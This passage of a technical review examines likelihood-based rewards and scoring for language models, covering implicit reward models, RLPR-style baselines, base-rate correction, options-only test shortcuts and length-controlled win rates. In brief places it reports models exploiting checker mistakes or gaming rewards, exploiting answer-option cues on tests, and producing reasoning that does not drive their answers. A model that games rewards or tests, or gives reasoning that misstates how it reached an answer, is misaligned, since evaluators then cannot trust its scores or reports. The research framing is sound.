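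A small experiment confirmed the direction of the effect. The researchers took prompts that ask whether a model agrees with a statement, and wrote four responses that agree and four that disagree. They trained four language models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters to prefer agreement. Both kinds of reward model ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models still scored 100%, while the implicit ones scored about 2%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Training had therefore taught the implicit models to prefer paraphrased disagreement. The experiment is close to the worst case because training used only eight fixed responses.

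### Paraphrases, translations and new subjects

The main experiments used six models of one to eight billion parameters from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of reward model from each of them on UltraFeedback, a large set of preference pairs from general chat. They then tested them on unseen UltraFeedback pairs, on the same pairs after GPT-4.1 had paraphrased the responses or translated them into French or Spanish, and on mathematics and code. In a second set of experiments, they trained on RewardMATH, a mathematics dataset. These are the average accuracies, in per cent:

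| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Unseen pairs | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback | Paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| RewardMATH | Unseen pairs | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| RewardMATH | Other mathematics | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

The implicit models were less accurate than the explicit ones on paraphrases and translations, as the theory predicts. But they were already 10.6 points behind on the original wording, and rewording lowered the explicit models' accuracy more, by 8.7 points compared with 4.4. Razin and colleagues reply that ordinary test responses also express familiar ideas in new words, so the implicit models' weakness already affects the first row. That is plausible, but then comparing the first two rows can't test the theory.

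The RewardMATH results are more convincing. Implicit and explicit models were equally accurate on unseen pairs from the same dataset, but on mathematics from RewardBench the implicit models fell to near chance while the explicit ones stayed almost perfect. The RewardBench problems and solutions were different, not paraphrases, so something other than wording might have contributed to the drop.

The researchers also tested whether two other differences between the models explain the gap. An implicit reward depends on the representations at every token, while an explicit reward uses only the last one, and an implicit reward also subtracts a reference model's log-probability. They trained explicit models on the representations at every token and implicit models without a reference model, and found that neither difference explains the gap.

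Under the theory, explicit models have no particular advantage on new subjects, and in the third row they were 9.9 points behind. The implicit models even did better on mathematics and code than on the chat data they were trained for. Razin and colleagues leave the reason open. The test data may be partly responsible. The code pairs come from RewardBench, where correct and incorrect programs often differ by only one or two tokens, so a score that reacts strongly to single tokens could have an advantage.

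Razin and colleagues also trained judges that answer whether a response is good, and used the probability of "Yes" as the reward. Their main conclusions about explicit reward models held for these judges too. Since a judge can take its score from a token probability and still avoid the weakness, the weakness seems to come from computing the reward from the probabilities of the response's own tokens.

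## The view that reasoning is worth what it adds to an answer's probability

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers need a way to decide which reasoning to encourage. On one view, reasoning is good to the extent that it makes a known correct answer more probable. The obvious baseline is the probability of the same answer without the reasoning.

Developers usually train these models by reinforcement learning. The model makes several attempts at a question, a program checks each final answer, and training makes the successful attempts more probable. This works well for mathematics and code, but checking is much harder in law or chemistry, where people can word a correct answer in many ways. A second model can check the answers instead, but it takes up memory, and the model in training may learn to exploit the checker's mistakes.

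Scoring by probability does not require a checker. The developer takes a question $x$ with a known correct answer $y^*$, called the reference answer, and has the model write its reasoning $z$. The developer then scores the reference answer instead of the model's own answer.

### Three rewards from the same probabilities

The simplest reward is the probability of the whole reference answer. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, call this method VeriFree and derive it from ordinary checking. If a checker pays 1 for the exact reference answer and 0 for anything else, the average payment after reasoning $z$ is

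$$\sum_{y} P(y \mid x, z)\,\mathbb{1}[y = y^*] = P(y^* \mid x, z)$$

Suppose some reasoning leaves the model with a 0.3 chance of answering correctly. A checker that grades the model's sampled answer would give a reward of 1 about three times in ten and 0 otherwise. VeriFree gives a reward of 0.3 every time, which has the same average and less noise. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, VeriFree raised the accuracy of an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model from 59.8% to 67.2%, compared with 65.9% for training with a verifier model. At 1.7 billion parameters, the two methods did equally well.

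The derivation assumes that only one wording is correct. If the reference answer is "8/5", reasoning that leads the model to write "1.6" receives almost no reward, which is another case of surface form competition. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such rewards, describes VeriFree as replacing the errors of model verifiers, which accept some wrong answers, with those of exact matching, which rejects some right ones. When Zhou and colleagues added equivalent correct answers to a mathematics dataset, accuracy improved only slightly. But mathematical answers are short and have few wordings, so recognizing only one wording could reduce accuracy more in other subjects.

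Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, replace the product of the token probabilities with their average. A third option is to use the log-likelihood of the answer. With $p_t$ for the probability of the reference answer's token $t$ after the reasoning, the three rewards are

$$R_{\text{prob}} = \prod_{t=1}^{m} p_t \qquad R_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m} p_t \qquad R_{\text{log}} = \sum_{t=1}^{m} \log p_t$$

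They treat unlikely tokens and long answers very differently. The first two columns below use an example from Yu and colleagues, a three-token answer whose last two tokens have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.9. The other columns are for an answer of 100 equally probable tokens:

| Reward | First token at 0.01 | First token at 0.05 | 100 tokens at 0.90 | 100 tokens at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.006 | 0.032 | 0.00003 | 0.006 |
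| Mean token probability | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Log-likelihood | −5.1 | −3.5 | −10.5 | −5.1 |

The probability reward multiplies the token probabilities together, so a small change in one token's probability can make the reward five times as large. This is undesirable when the token was unlikely only because the model preferred a synonym. If the reward averages the probabilities instead, one token out of three can lower it by at most a third of its maximum value.

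The average can also score bad reasoning too highly. Suppose the reference answer is "the Pacific Ocean" and the reasoning has led the model to the Atlantic. The model might give "the" a probability of 0.9, "Pacific" 0.01 and "Ocean" 0.99, because it follows "Pacific". The average is 0.63, although the model would almost never give the right answer. The probability reward would be 0.009.

The mean token probability seems to work well in practice. Yu and colleagues had people grade eight responses to each of 100 prompts, half of them mathematical, and measured how well each reward ranked correct responses above incorrect ones. Guessing would score 0.5. On the general prompts, a rule-based checker scored 0.61, a trained verifier model 0.69, and the mean token probability about 0.90. On the mathematical prompts, the rule-based checker already scored 0.95, which left little room for improvement.

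### RLPR's correction

An easy question, or an answer the model would have guessed anyway, gives every attempt a high reward. Yu and colleagues therefore treat the reward as the sum of the reasoning's contribution and everything else, and estimate the second part by scoring the reference answer with no reasoning in front of it. If $r$ is the mean token probability with reasoning and $r'$ is the same quantity without it, the corrected reward is

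$$\hat{r} = \text{clip}_{[0,1]}(r - r')$$

Clipping replaces any value below 0 with 0 and any value above 1 with 1. The score is like the PMI score, except that the reasoning takes the place of the question and the score uses probabilities instead of their logarithms.

To test the parts of the method, the researchers removed them one at a time and trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model again. TheoremQA asks for the application of scientific theorems, and Minerva is a mathematics test:

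| Training method | TheoremQA | Minerva |
|---|---|---|
| Full RLPR | 55.4 | 56.5 |
| Without the correction | 52.7 | 54.1 |
| Without filtering out questions whose rewards barely vary | 52.5 | 55.1 |
| With the whole answer's likelihood instead of the average | 33.5 | 34.2 |

The correction adds 2.7 and 2.4 points in the two settings, but each gain is a single figure with no indication of how much results vary between training runs. Using the average has a much larger effect. Without it, training lowered the model's scores from their starting values of 41.4% and 37.6%.

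### Why a constant baseline cancels

The gain from the correction looks like evidence that the baseline removed a bias. But the most common training methods already remove anything that all attempts at a question have in common. In GRPO, whose formula Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, set out, the model makes $G$ attempts at one question. Training then pushes each attempt up or down in proportion to its advantage:

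$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\text{standard deviation of } r_1, \ldots, r_G}$$

Here $\bar{r}$ is the average reward of the $G$ attempts. Now subtract the same number $c$ from every reward. The average also falls by $c$, so

$$(r_i - c) - (\bar{r} - c) = r_i - \bar{r}$$

and the standard deviation doesn't change either. A related method, RLOO, compares each attempt with the average of the others. According to *Le Critique* (2026), its advantages differ from GRPO's only by a constant factor if GRPO omits the division by the standard deviation, so the baseline cancels there as well.

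RLPR's baseline is such a constant, because the score without reasoning depends on the question, the reference answer and the model, which are the same for all eight attempts that RLPR compares. Under a group comparison, subtraction alone would therefore not change training. Yu and colleagues make a similar point about dividing the reward by the answer's length, which they call redundant for GRPO, but they do not make it about the baseline.

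What remains is the clipping. (Only its lower limit matters, since a difference between two probabilities can't exceed 1.) Suppose three attempts have rewards of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the baseline is 0.3:

| | First attempt | Second attempt | Third attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Compared with the group average | +0.17 | −0.03 | −0.13 |
| Reward minus baseline | 0.2 | 0 | −0.1 |
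| Compared with the group average | +0.17 | −0.03 | −0.13 |
| Clipped reward | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Compared with the group average | +0.13 | −0.07 | −0.07 |

After clipping, the rewards are 0.2, 0 and 0, so training discourages the last two attempts equally, even though the second's reasoning did no harm and the third's made the right answer less probable. If every attempt falls below the baseline, all the rewards become zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

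There is a case for discarding the differences between attempts whose reasoning lowers the right answer's probability. The developer may not want to encourage the least harmful of these attempts, and the differences may be mostly noise. The ablation suggests that discarding them helps. But the baseline then matters only as the threshold below which rewards stop counting, and the experiment tests no other threshold. The 2.7 points are therefore not evidence that the answer's probability without reasoning was distorting the comparison.

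Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025) use the same baseline without the clipping in *RLP*, a method for training on ordinary text. The model writes a short thought before predicting the next token. Its reward is the token's log-probability after the thought, minus the log-probability without a thought under a slightly older average of the model. They describe this lag as protection against the model gaming its reward. But the method then compares several thoughts about the same token, all with the same baseline, so by the paper's own formulas the baseline has no effect on what the model learns, and any gain must come from comparing thoughts with each other. The baseline does make the reward easier to interpret, since a positive value means that thinking helped. RLP raised a 1.7-billion-parameter model's average on a set of mathematics and science tests from 30.3% to 36.0%, against 30.9%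 for ordinary training on the same text.

Subtracting a baseline changes how attempts compare only if the baseline differs between them. *IG-Search* (2026) trains models that look up documents as they reason, and rewards each search by how much the retrieved documents raise the log-probability of the right answer compared with random documents, which serve as the counter-hypothesis. Attempts that search at different points, after different earlier steps, will generally have different baselines. The choice of counter-hypothesis did affect the results here, and an empty context worked worst, mainly on questions that need several searches. *InfoMem* (2026) scores the answer with the notes that a model has taken on a long text, then subtracts the answer's score without those notes. That baseline is the same for every attempt, so it would cancel in any comparison that subtracts the group's average.

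### Short answers and long ones

In February 2026, Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues compared the rewards directly in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*. They trained two three-billion-parameter models, from the Llama and Qwen families, with four rewards: the answer's probability, its mean token probability, its log-likelihood and its log-likelihood per token. They also tested JEPO, which takes the logarithm of the answer's average probability over several attempts. For comparison, they trained some models with an ordinary checker and others to give the reference answer without reasoning. None of the likelihood rewards included RLPR's subtraction or clipping.

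Two of the datasets, MATH and DeepScaleR, have short mathematical answers that a program can check. The other two have long answers. Alpaca contains general instructions, and NuminaProof contains theorems with proofs.

On the short answers, every reward worked. These are the accuracies, in per cent, when the model always chose its most probable next token:

| Model and dataset | Before training | Checker | Probability | Mean token probability | Log-likelihood |
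|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MATH | 17.1 | 42.7 | 44.2 | 44.0 | 43.3 |
| Qwen, MATH | 21.2 | 55.9 | 56.5 | 57.4 | 56.8 |
| Llama, DeepScaleR | 10.1 | 28.6 | 31.8 | 30.8 | 32.4 |
| Qwen, DeepScaleR | 14.0 | 38.3 | 38.7 | 39.2 | 37.9 |

The differences between the likelihood rewards are small, and the figures average only two training runs. But when the models sampled answers at random according to their probabilities, log-likelihood training did much worse. It gave Qwen an accuracy of 44.2% on MATH, compared with 55.4% for training with a checker.

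This is because lowering the right answer's probability from 0.01 to 0.0001 reduces the probability reward by only about 0.01, but reduces the log-likelihood reward by 4.6. A model trained on log-likelihood therefore keeps some probability on every plausible answer, so random sampling sometimes picks a wrong one. Spreading probability this way also makes the model less often confidently wrong. On MATH, Llama's perplexity on the reference answers was 2.2 after log-likelihood training and 13.9 after training with a checker.

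The rewards separated on long answers. Kwiatkowski and colleagues could not check these automatically, so they measured perplexity:

| Model and dataset | Before training | Probability | Mean token probability | Log-likelihood | Trained without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, NuminaProof | 3.62 | 3.62 | 3.05 | 3.04 | 3.04 |
| Qwen, NuminaProof | 3.27 | 3.27 | 2.78 | 2.77 | 2.77 |
| Llama, Alpaca | 3.85 | 4.84 | 2.59 | 2.56 | 2.56 |
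| Qwen, Alpaca | 4.04 | 3.66 | 2.46 | 2.44 | 2.44 |

The probability reward failed because the chance of reproducing a long text word for word is practically zero. After training, the proofs had an average log-probability of about −1.1 per token. At that rate, a 100-token proof has a probability of about $10^{-48}$, and reasoning that made it a hundred times as probable would raise the reward by far too little to learn from. A log-probability reward would rise by 4.6 for the same improvement, however improbable the proof was to begin with. VeriFree avoided this problem by training only on answers of fewer than seven tokens.

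Kwiatkowski and colleagues conclude that log-likelihood is the only reward that performs well in every setting, but their results support a weaker claim. The probability of the whole answer clearly performed worst, while the mean token probability came within 0.03 of log-likelihood on every long-answer test. Perplexity also favours models trained on log-likelihood, because it is itself a log-likelihood measure.

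The successful rewards also didn't teach the models to reason about long answers. Llama's reasoning before each proof averaged 474 tokens at the start of training and 9 at the end, including the tokens that mark where the reasoning begins and stops. The models had almost stopped reasoning, and their perplexity matched that of models trained without reasoning. On the short mathematical answers, log-likelihood training also shortened the reasoning at first, but it later became longer again.

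The researchers found a likely reason for the initial fall. Before training, shorter reasoning tended to go with a higher log-likelihood for the reference answer, so it tended to earn a higher reward from the start. They tried penalising short reasoning and, separately, holding the model closer to its starting point. Both methods kept the reasoning long but made the results worse. When they first trained the model to produce the reference answers after its own reasoning, the length stabilised, but performance only equalled that of training without reasoning.

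They have no full explanation for why the reasoning never recovers. Long reasoning may take longer to train, since in an earlier study JEPO eventually beat training without reasoning, after about ten times as much training. A long answer may also give the model room to work things out as it writes, making separate reasoning unnecessary.

Besides rewarding the reasoning, log-likelihood training directly trains the model to produce the reference answer after whatever reasoning came first. Zhou and colleagues object that this could teach the model to give answers that don't follow from its reasoning. If the reasoning ends with 7 apples and the correct answer is 6, the model learns to write "6" anyway. VeriFree gives this part of the training little weight when the reasoning makes the reference answer improbable. The accuracy figures above show no sign of harm, but they count only the final answer,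 so they wouldn't reveal this problem.

Some evidence suggests that likelihood rewards help most where answers are hardest to check. In *GeneralThinker*, Piao and Park (2026) trained small Qwen2.5 models on the same mixed data with either a right-or-wrong reward or a log-likelihood reward. Average accuracy on mathematics and science was 31.5% with both rewards, but on general tests it was 36.4% with the log-likelihood reward and 34.6% with the right-or-wrong reward.

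### Does a more probable answer mean better reasoning?

These rewards depend on the right answer being more probable after good reasoning than after bad. Kao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Probability-Based Reinforcement Learning From Posterior Concentration*, found that this held less reliably as reasoning got longer. On two sets of difficult questions, the gap between the rewards for attempts that ended in right answers and those that ended in wrong ones narrowed as length increased. The rewards for different attempts at the same question also varied less, which leaves little difference for a group comparison to use.

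Yu and colleagues found almost no correlation between reward and length (−0.06 on average), but the two results are compatible. A reward can have the same average at every length and still separate good attempts from bad less well as length increases. RLPR also limited its responses to 3,072 tokens.

Kao and colleagues' theoretical explanation is weaker than their measurements. The log-likelihood of an answer after some reasoning is that of the reasoning and answer together, minus that of the reasoning alone. Kao and colleagues argue that this difference should become similar across attempts, because long texts from one model tend to have similar log-likelihoods per token. But texts with similar averages can have very different totals, since a gap of 0.001 per token adds up to 10 over 10,000 tokens. Their proof handles this by assuming that the remaining differences between attempts shrink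 to zero, which for attempts of equal length is the same as assuming the conclusion.

The proposed remedy is to avoid questions likely to produce near-identical rewards and to penalise unnecessary length. This approach beat RLPR on six of seven benchmarks, by up to four points.

Even when the reward distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, it measures where the reasoning leads, and bad reasoning can lead to the right answer. If the model writes "it is probably 6" without any working, and the answer is 6, the reward is close to its maximum. A careful derivation with an error in its last line gets almost no reward. The usual defence is that luck averages out. The model writes its reasoning before it sees the reference answer, so guessing is rewarded only as often as the guesses are right.

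That defence fails when shortcuts often work. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures that rewarding final answers encourages models to guess an answer and then verify it, because the reward is the same whether the model derived the answer or searched for it. If the conjecture is right, it also applies to VeriFree, whose reward is the expected value of an exact-match check.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested whether models use the reasoning they learn to produce when only the final answer is rewarded. They trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model this way on each of 40 puzzle-like tasks. They scored the importance of the reasoning by cutting it off after each token and comparing the probability of the model's answer with its probability after the full reasoning. If the answer is as probable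 after the first few words as at the end, the rest made no difference and the score is close to zero. They also gave the reasoning, with any statement of the answer removed, to a second model and checked whether that model reached the same answer with and without seeing the question.

During training, the reasoning became less important on 19 of the 40 tasks and less sufficient for the second model on 17. Gains in accuracy were not significantly correlated with gains in importance. On tasks where importance and sufficiency both ended low, a model trained to answer immediately did about 5 points better than the one trained to reason. On tasks where either ended high, the model trained to reason did 18 points better.

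The rewards in this experiment came from rule-based checks, so it is only indirect evidence of what probability rewards would do. It does show a use for the comparison that RLPR's baseline was meant to make. The importance measure also compares the answer's probability with reasoning to its probability with less reasoning, but its baselines come from each attempt's own unfinished reasoning. These baselines differ between attempts, so they don't cancel out when attempts in a group are compared. When Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues added this measure to the reward for correct answers, the model relied more on its reasoning, the second model could follow that reasoning better, and accuracy stayed about the same. The measure still has to be combined with the reward for correct answers because it registers any change in probability, including one caused by a mistake.

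## Whether the baseline holds only bias or also evidence

A model's preference among answers before it reads the question can be a nuisance or useful knowledge. Subtracting it helped on OpenBookQA, where the right answers tend to be unusual phrases, and hurt on HellaSwag, where many wrong answers are absurd. Under a standard statistical rule, the right amount to subtract depends on how often each answer is correct in the cases being judged, which can't be determined from the model's scores.

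### Correcting for base rates

The base rate of an answer is the share of cases in which it is right. *Shift Happens* (2021) defines prior probability shift as a change in the base rates while the distribution of cases within each answer stays the same. If a model has learned from cases where "yes" is usually right, and an evaluator applies it to cases where "yes" and "no" are right equally often, the model's probabilities will favour "yes" too much.

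Write $P(y)$ for the model's own prior and $\pi(y)$ for the base rate of answer $y$ in the cases being judged. By Bayes' rule, the probability of $y$ in a new case $x$ is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto P(x \mid y)\,\pi(y)$$

For a given case, $P(x \mid y)$ is proportional to $P(y \mid x)/P(y)$, as in the derivation of PMI. Substituting this gives

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto P(y \mid x)\,\frac{\pi(y)}{P(y)}$$

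The evaluator divides out the model's prior and multiplies by the prior of the cases being judged. *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (2022) describes the formula as well known, and *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) derives a version for two-way classifiers. In logarithms, the score is

$$\log P(y \mid x) - \log P(y) + \log \pi(y)$$

Raw likelihood and PMI are special cases. If the base rates equal the model's prior, the last two terms cancel and leave the raw log-likelihood. If every answer is equally common, the last term is constant and the ranking is the same as under full PMI.

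Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and its prior for "yes" is 0.8:

| | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Model's probability | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Model's prior | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Probability divided by prior | 0.75 | 2 |
| Multiplied by base rates of 80% and 20% | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Multiplied by base rates of 50% and 50% | 0.375 | 1 |

The case lowered the model's probability of "yes" from 0.8 to 0.6, which is evidence for "no" whatever the base rate. That evidence is too weak to outweigh a base rate of "yes" above about 73%, so "yes" is the better answer if 80% of true answers are "yes", and "no" is better if half are.

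The rule also needs accurate probabilities. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) notes that classifiers are often overconfident and need to be calibrated first, meaning their probabilities are adjusted to match how often they are right. If "yes" were correct in 70% of the cases where the model gave it a probability of 0.6, the threshold would fall from 73% to 63%.

PMI therefore assumes that every option is equally likely to be right before anyone reads the question. This is often reasonable for a fixed list of labels, so *Mitigating Word Bias in Zero-shot Prompt-based Classifiers* (2023) treats a label word's high prior as a bias to remove. The assumption is much less reasonable for "hang it up to drown", which would hardly ever be the right answer.

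### Captions scored without the image

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Role of Language Priors in Vision-Language Models*, applied this rule to models that write text about images. The task is to pick the right caption for an image from several candidates. They scored each caption by its average log-probability per token given the image, then subtracted a weighted score for the same caption without the image:

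$$\log P(\text{caption} \mid \text{image}) - \alpha \log P(\text{caption})$$

The weight $\alpha$ corresponds to $\lambda$ in the general formula. Choosing a value for it amounts to assuming that the base rates of the test captions are proportional to $P(\text{caption})^{1-\alpha}$, a flattened version of the model's prior.

The researchers estimated the prior by giving the model images of random noise. One to three noise images worked as well as averaging over thousands of training images.

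The benchmarks create their wrong captions in different ways. ARO-Flickr shuffles the words of the right caption, which produces captions such as "white a duck spreads its wings in while the water". A model can reject these without using the image. Given only noise in place of the image, the BLIP model chose the right caption 99.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. The real image raised this only to 99.5%.

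SugarCrepe has more realistic wrong captions. In Winoground and EqBen, the model must match two captions to two images, and scores only if it gets both images right. A model that always prefers the more common caption gets one right and one wrong, so it scores nothing. These are the results for BLIP, in per cent:

| Benchmark | Prior kept (weight 0) | Prior removed (weight 1) | Tuned weight | Result with tuned weight |
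|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARO-Flickr | 99.5 | 44.5 | about 0 | 99.5 |
| SugarCrepe, replaced words | 93.3 | 83.2 | between 0 and 1 | 95.1 |
| ImageNet (1,000 labels) | 18.6 | 36.2 | 0.67 | 40.0 |
| Flickr30K | 34.6 | 58.7 | 0.72 | 63.6 |
| COCO | 19.7 | 46.2 | 0.82 | 48.0 |
| Winoground | 27.5 | 33.7 | 0.86 | 36.6 |
| EqBen | 9.6 | 19.8 | 0.99 | 19.8 |

No fixed weight on the prior works for every benchmark. Subtracting the prior in full lowered the score by 55 points on ARO-Flickr and raised it by 26 on COCO. On SugarCrepe, full subtraction did worse than no subtraction, although the wrong captions are realistic. Choosing captions by the prior alone was right 75.9% of the time there, compared with 50% for guessing, so the prior contained both evidence and bias.

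Other results in the study suggest that a tuned weight corrects for errors in the model's probabilities as well as for a change in base rates, so the best weight is probably not the share of the prior that is bias. ImageNet's test images are spread evenly over its labels, so the theory predicts a weight of 1, but the best weight was 0.67. Lin and colleagues also found that subtraction could improve accuracy on the model's own training data, where the base rates match the prior and the best weight should be 0. They suggest that the model gives common captions too much probability even when it has the image.

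### Answering from the options alone

Hiding the question in a multiple-choice test is equivalent to hiding the image. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, gave four models only the lettered options from ARC, MMLU and HellaSwag. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, the model clearly beat a rule that always picks the most frequent letter. Llama 2 70B chose the right HellaSwag ending 58.5% of the time without seeing the passage.

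Memorisation was one possible reason. The researchers tested this by showing the models each question with four blank options or four copies of the right answer, so that only a model that remembered the correct letter could succeed. The models almost never did better than always choosing the most frequent letter.

They then asked the models to judge each option separately as true or false. On ARC and MMLU, the models did worse this way than when they saw all the options together, so some of the useful information lies in how the options relate to one another. A no-question baseline in cloze scoring can't contain that information, because it scores each option alone. In letter scoring, the baseline prompt includes the whole list, so subtracting the baseline removes that information too.

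A model can also infer the question from the options. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the options are Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might choose the soda can because it is the only drink, which is a poor reason. Or it might infer that the question is about recycling, which requires some of the knowledge the question was written to test.

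In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) looked for both strategies in the written reasoning of newer models. GPT-5 answered 55.7% of ARC questions correctly from the options alone. When a model's reasoning included a guess at the question, the guess matched the real question's meaning 83% of the time if the model's answer was right and 9% of the time if it was wrong. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model chose, though this reasoning passed the researchers' checks, such as whether another model could predict the answer from it.

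These results make it hard to treat options-only accuracy as a measure of cheating, but the options do contain cues unrelated to knowledge. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a four-billion-parameter model to pick the right answer without seeing the question. It scored 39% on MMLU, where guessing would score 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing would score 10%. MMLU-Pro adds wrong options written by GPT-4 Turbo, and their style may differ from that of the original options. The trained model scored 87% on HellaSwag and 93% on GoldenSwag, a cleaned-up subset of HellaSwag.

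A classifier trained to find such cues shows that they exist, but a model that sees the question may not use them. Without that training, the same four-billion-parameter model scored 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. Subtracting options-only accuracy from ordinary accuracy also doesn't measure how much a model knows, because the model may answer the same items correctly from knowledge once it sees the question.

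*BenchMarker* therefore counts an item as having a shortcut only if models solve it from the options alone but guess the question wrong. When GPT-5 compared the guessed and real questions, the resulting labels agreed with human labels 82% of the time. The labels identify items for the benchmark's makers to repair.

Whether a cue counts as evidence also depends on the purpose of the test. If wrong options written by a model have a recognisable style, that style is good evidence about which option is right, but a tested model that relies on it may not know any science. Subtracting the baseline can therefore make a knowledge test more valid while lowering measured accuracy. Chandak and colleagues avoid the cues altogether by having the model write an answer without seeing the options and a second model compare it with the reference answer.

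### Length-controlled win rates

Length is a harder case because a longer response can contain more of what the reader wants. AlpacaEval, a widely used test of chatbots, uses a prompted judge to compare a model's responses to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model. The win rate is the average probability that the judge prefers the tested model.

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, showed how easily length changes the win rate. A version of GPT-4 had a win rate of 22.9% against its own ordinary responses when told to be concise, and 64.3% when asked for as much detail as possible. They wanted to know what the win rate would be if both models' responses were equally long.

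To estimate this, they fitted a logistic regression to the judge's past verdicts. It predicts the log-odds that model $m$ beats baseline $b$ on instruction $x$:

$$\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_{m,b}\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{\text{length difference}}{\text{its standard deviation}}\right)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}$$

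The first term represents the models' general strength, and the last lets a model do better on some instructions than on others. The tanh function in the middle term makes the effect of length level off when the length difference is large. The length-controlled win rate is the average of the predicted probabilities with the middle term set to zero.

Suppose the model and instruction terms add up to −0.4 and the length term is 0.8. The regression then predicts a 60% chance of winning at the responses' actual lengths and 40% at equal length. Removing the length term is baseline subtraction on the log-odds scale, with equal length as the counter-hypothesis.

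With this correction, the concise version of GPT-4 had a win rate of 41.9% and the detailed version 51.6%. The correction also brought the ranking of 38 models closer to that of Chatbot Arena, where people vote on anonymous responses, raising the rank correlation from 0.94 to 0.98. With so few models, however, this improvement falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

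Dubois and colleagues treat length as an undesirable mediator, a causal route by which the choice of model affects the verdict without reflecting quality. But a better model may write longer responses because it covers more of the question. The regression measures how verdicts vary with length and can't separate out the variation due to useful content.

The researchers tested an attack that cut most of GPT-4's responses to a few characters and left intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%. Simple length control raised it to 25.9%, because the regression attributed the losses to shortness. A penalty on large length effects lowered it to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw figure. The shortened responses lost because they no longer answered the question, so the correction removed a real difference in quality.

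### Desirability and information mass

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, tried to separate what is good about a long response from its length. They propose that the quality a judge sees is the sum of desirability and information mass. Desirability is the probability that the judge accepts the response. They take it to depend on properties such as correctness, consistency and lack of toxicity, and not on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the response, which they measure by conditional entropy, and it generally grows with length.

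One experiment changed desirability while keeping entropy about the same. When the prompt asked for bias, contradictions, bad logic or irrelevant detail, GPT-4's responses lost to its ordinary ones. Pasting the same response three times tripled the length but also lowered the win rate below 50%, so the judge was not simply favoring longer responses. A second experiment changed entropy by prompting for concise or detailed responses. The judge preferred detailed responses to ordinary ones and ordinary ones to concise ones.

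The experiments support a weaker claim than the formula implies. Entropy measures how varied a text is, not whether a reader wants the information. When GPT-4 wrote to set lengths, its win rate rose from 20.7% at about 150 words to 71.2% at about 700, then fell to 67.0% at about 900, while entropy kept rising. Hu and colleagues attribute the fall to lower desirability. Without a separate measure of desirability, the theory could explain a rise or a fall equally well.

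Their remedy, AdapAlpaca, compares each response with a reference response in the same 200-word range, so no regression is needed. They also had 25 people who work with language models compare the responses. These are the win rates for GPT-4 under three instructions, in per cent:

| Instruction | People | Judge, raw | Judge, length-controlled | People, similar lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8 | 16.0 | 35.2 | 29.6 |
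| Be detailed | 61.6 | 65.8 | 54.1 | 56.0 |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7 | 70.2 | 49.4 | 58.9 |

The people disliked the concise responses even more than the judge did. The raw win rate was closer to people's choices than the length-controlled win rate in all three rows, and in all six corresponding comparisons for Llama 3 70B and Qwen1.5 72B. Hu and colleagues conclude that correcting for length afterwards is unreliable.

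This is a partly unfair test of length control, which is meant to predict the result at equal lengths. The last column is a better standard. The length-controlled rate was closer to it than the raw rate was in all three rows, and in six of the nine comparisons overall. But the length-controlled rates for the concise Llama and Qwen responses were still far too high, at 26% and 31%, when people chose those responses only 7% and 9% of the time at similar lengths.

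### When length carries information

Which column to use depends on the decision. Someone choosing a chatbot will read its responses at their actual length, so the first column is more relevant. A developer who wants to know whether training improved the content or only made it longer needs a comparison at similar lengths. Hu and colleagues made that comparison for three Tülu 2 models before and after DPO. DPO raised the win rate by 4.7 to 8.3 points on AlpacaEval and by 3.2 to 7.0 points at similar lengths, so most of the gain did not depend on longer responses.

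People's votes aren't a perfect standard either. Hu and colleagues found that the preferred response was generally the longer one in 14 common preference datasets. People may value the extra content, or they too may be biased toward length.

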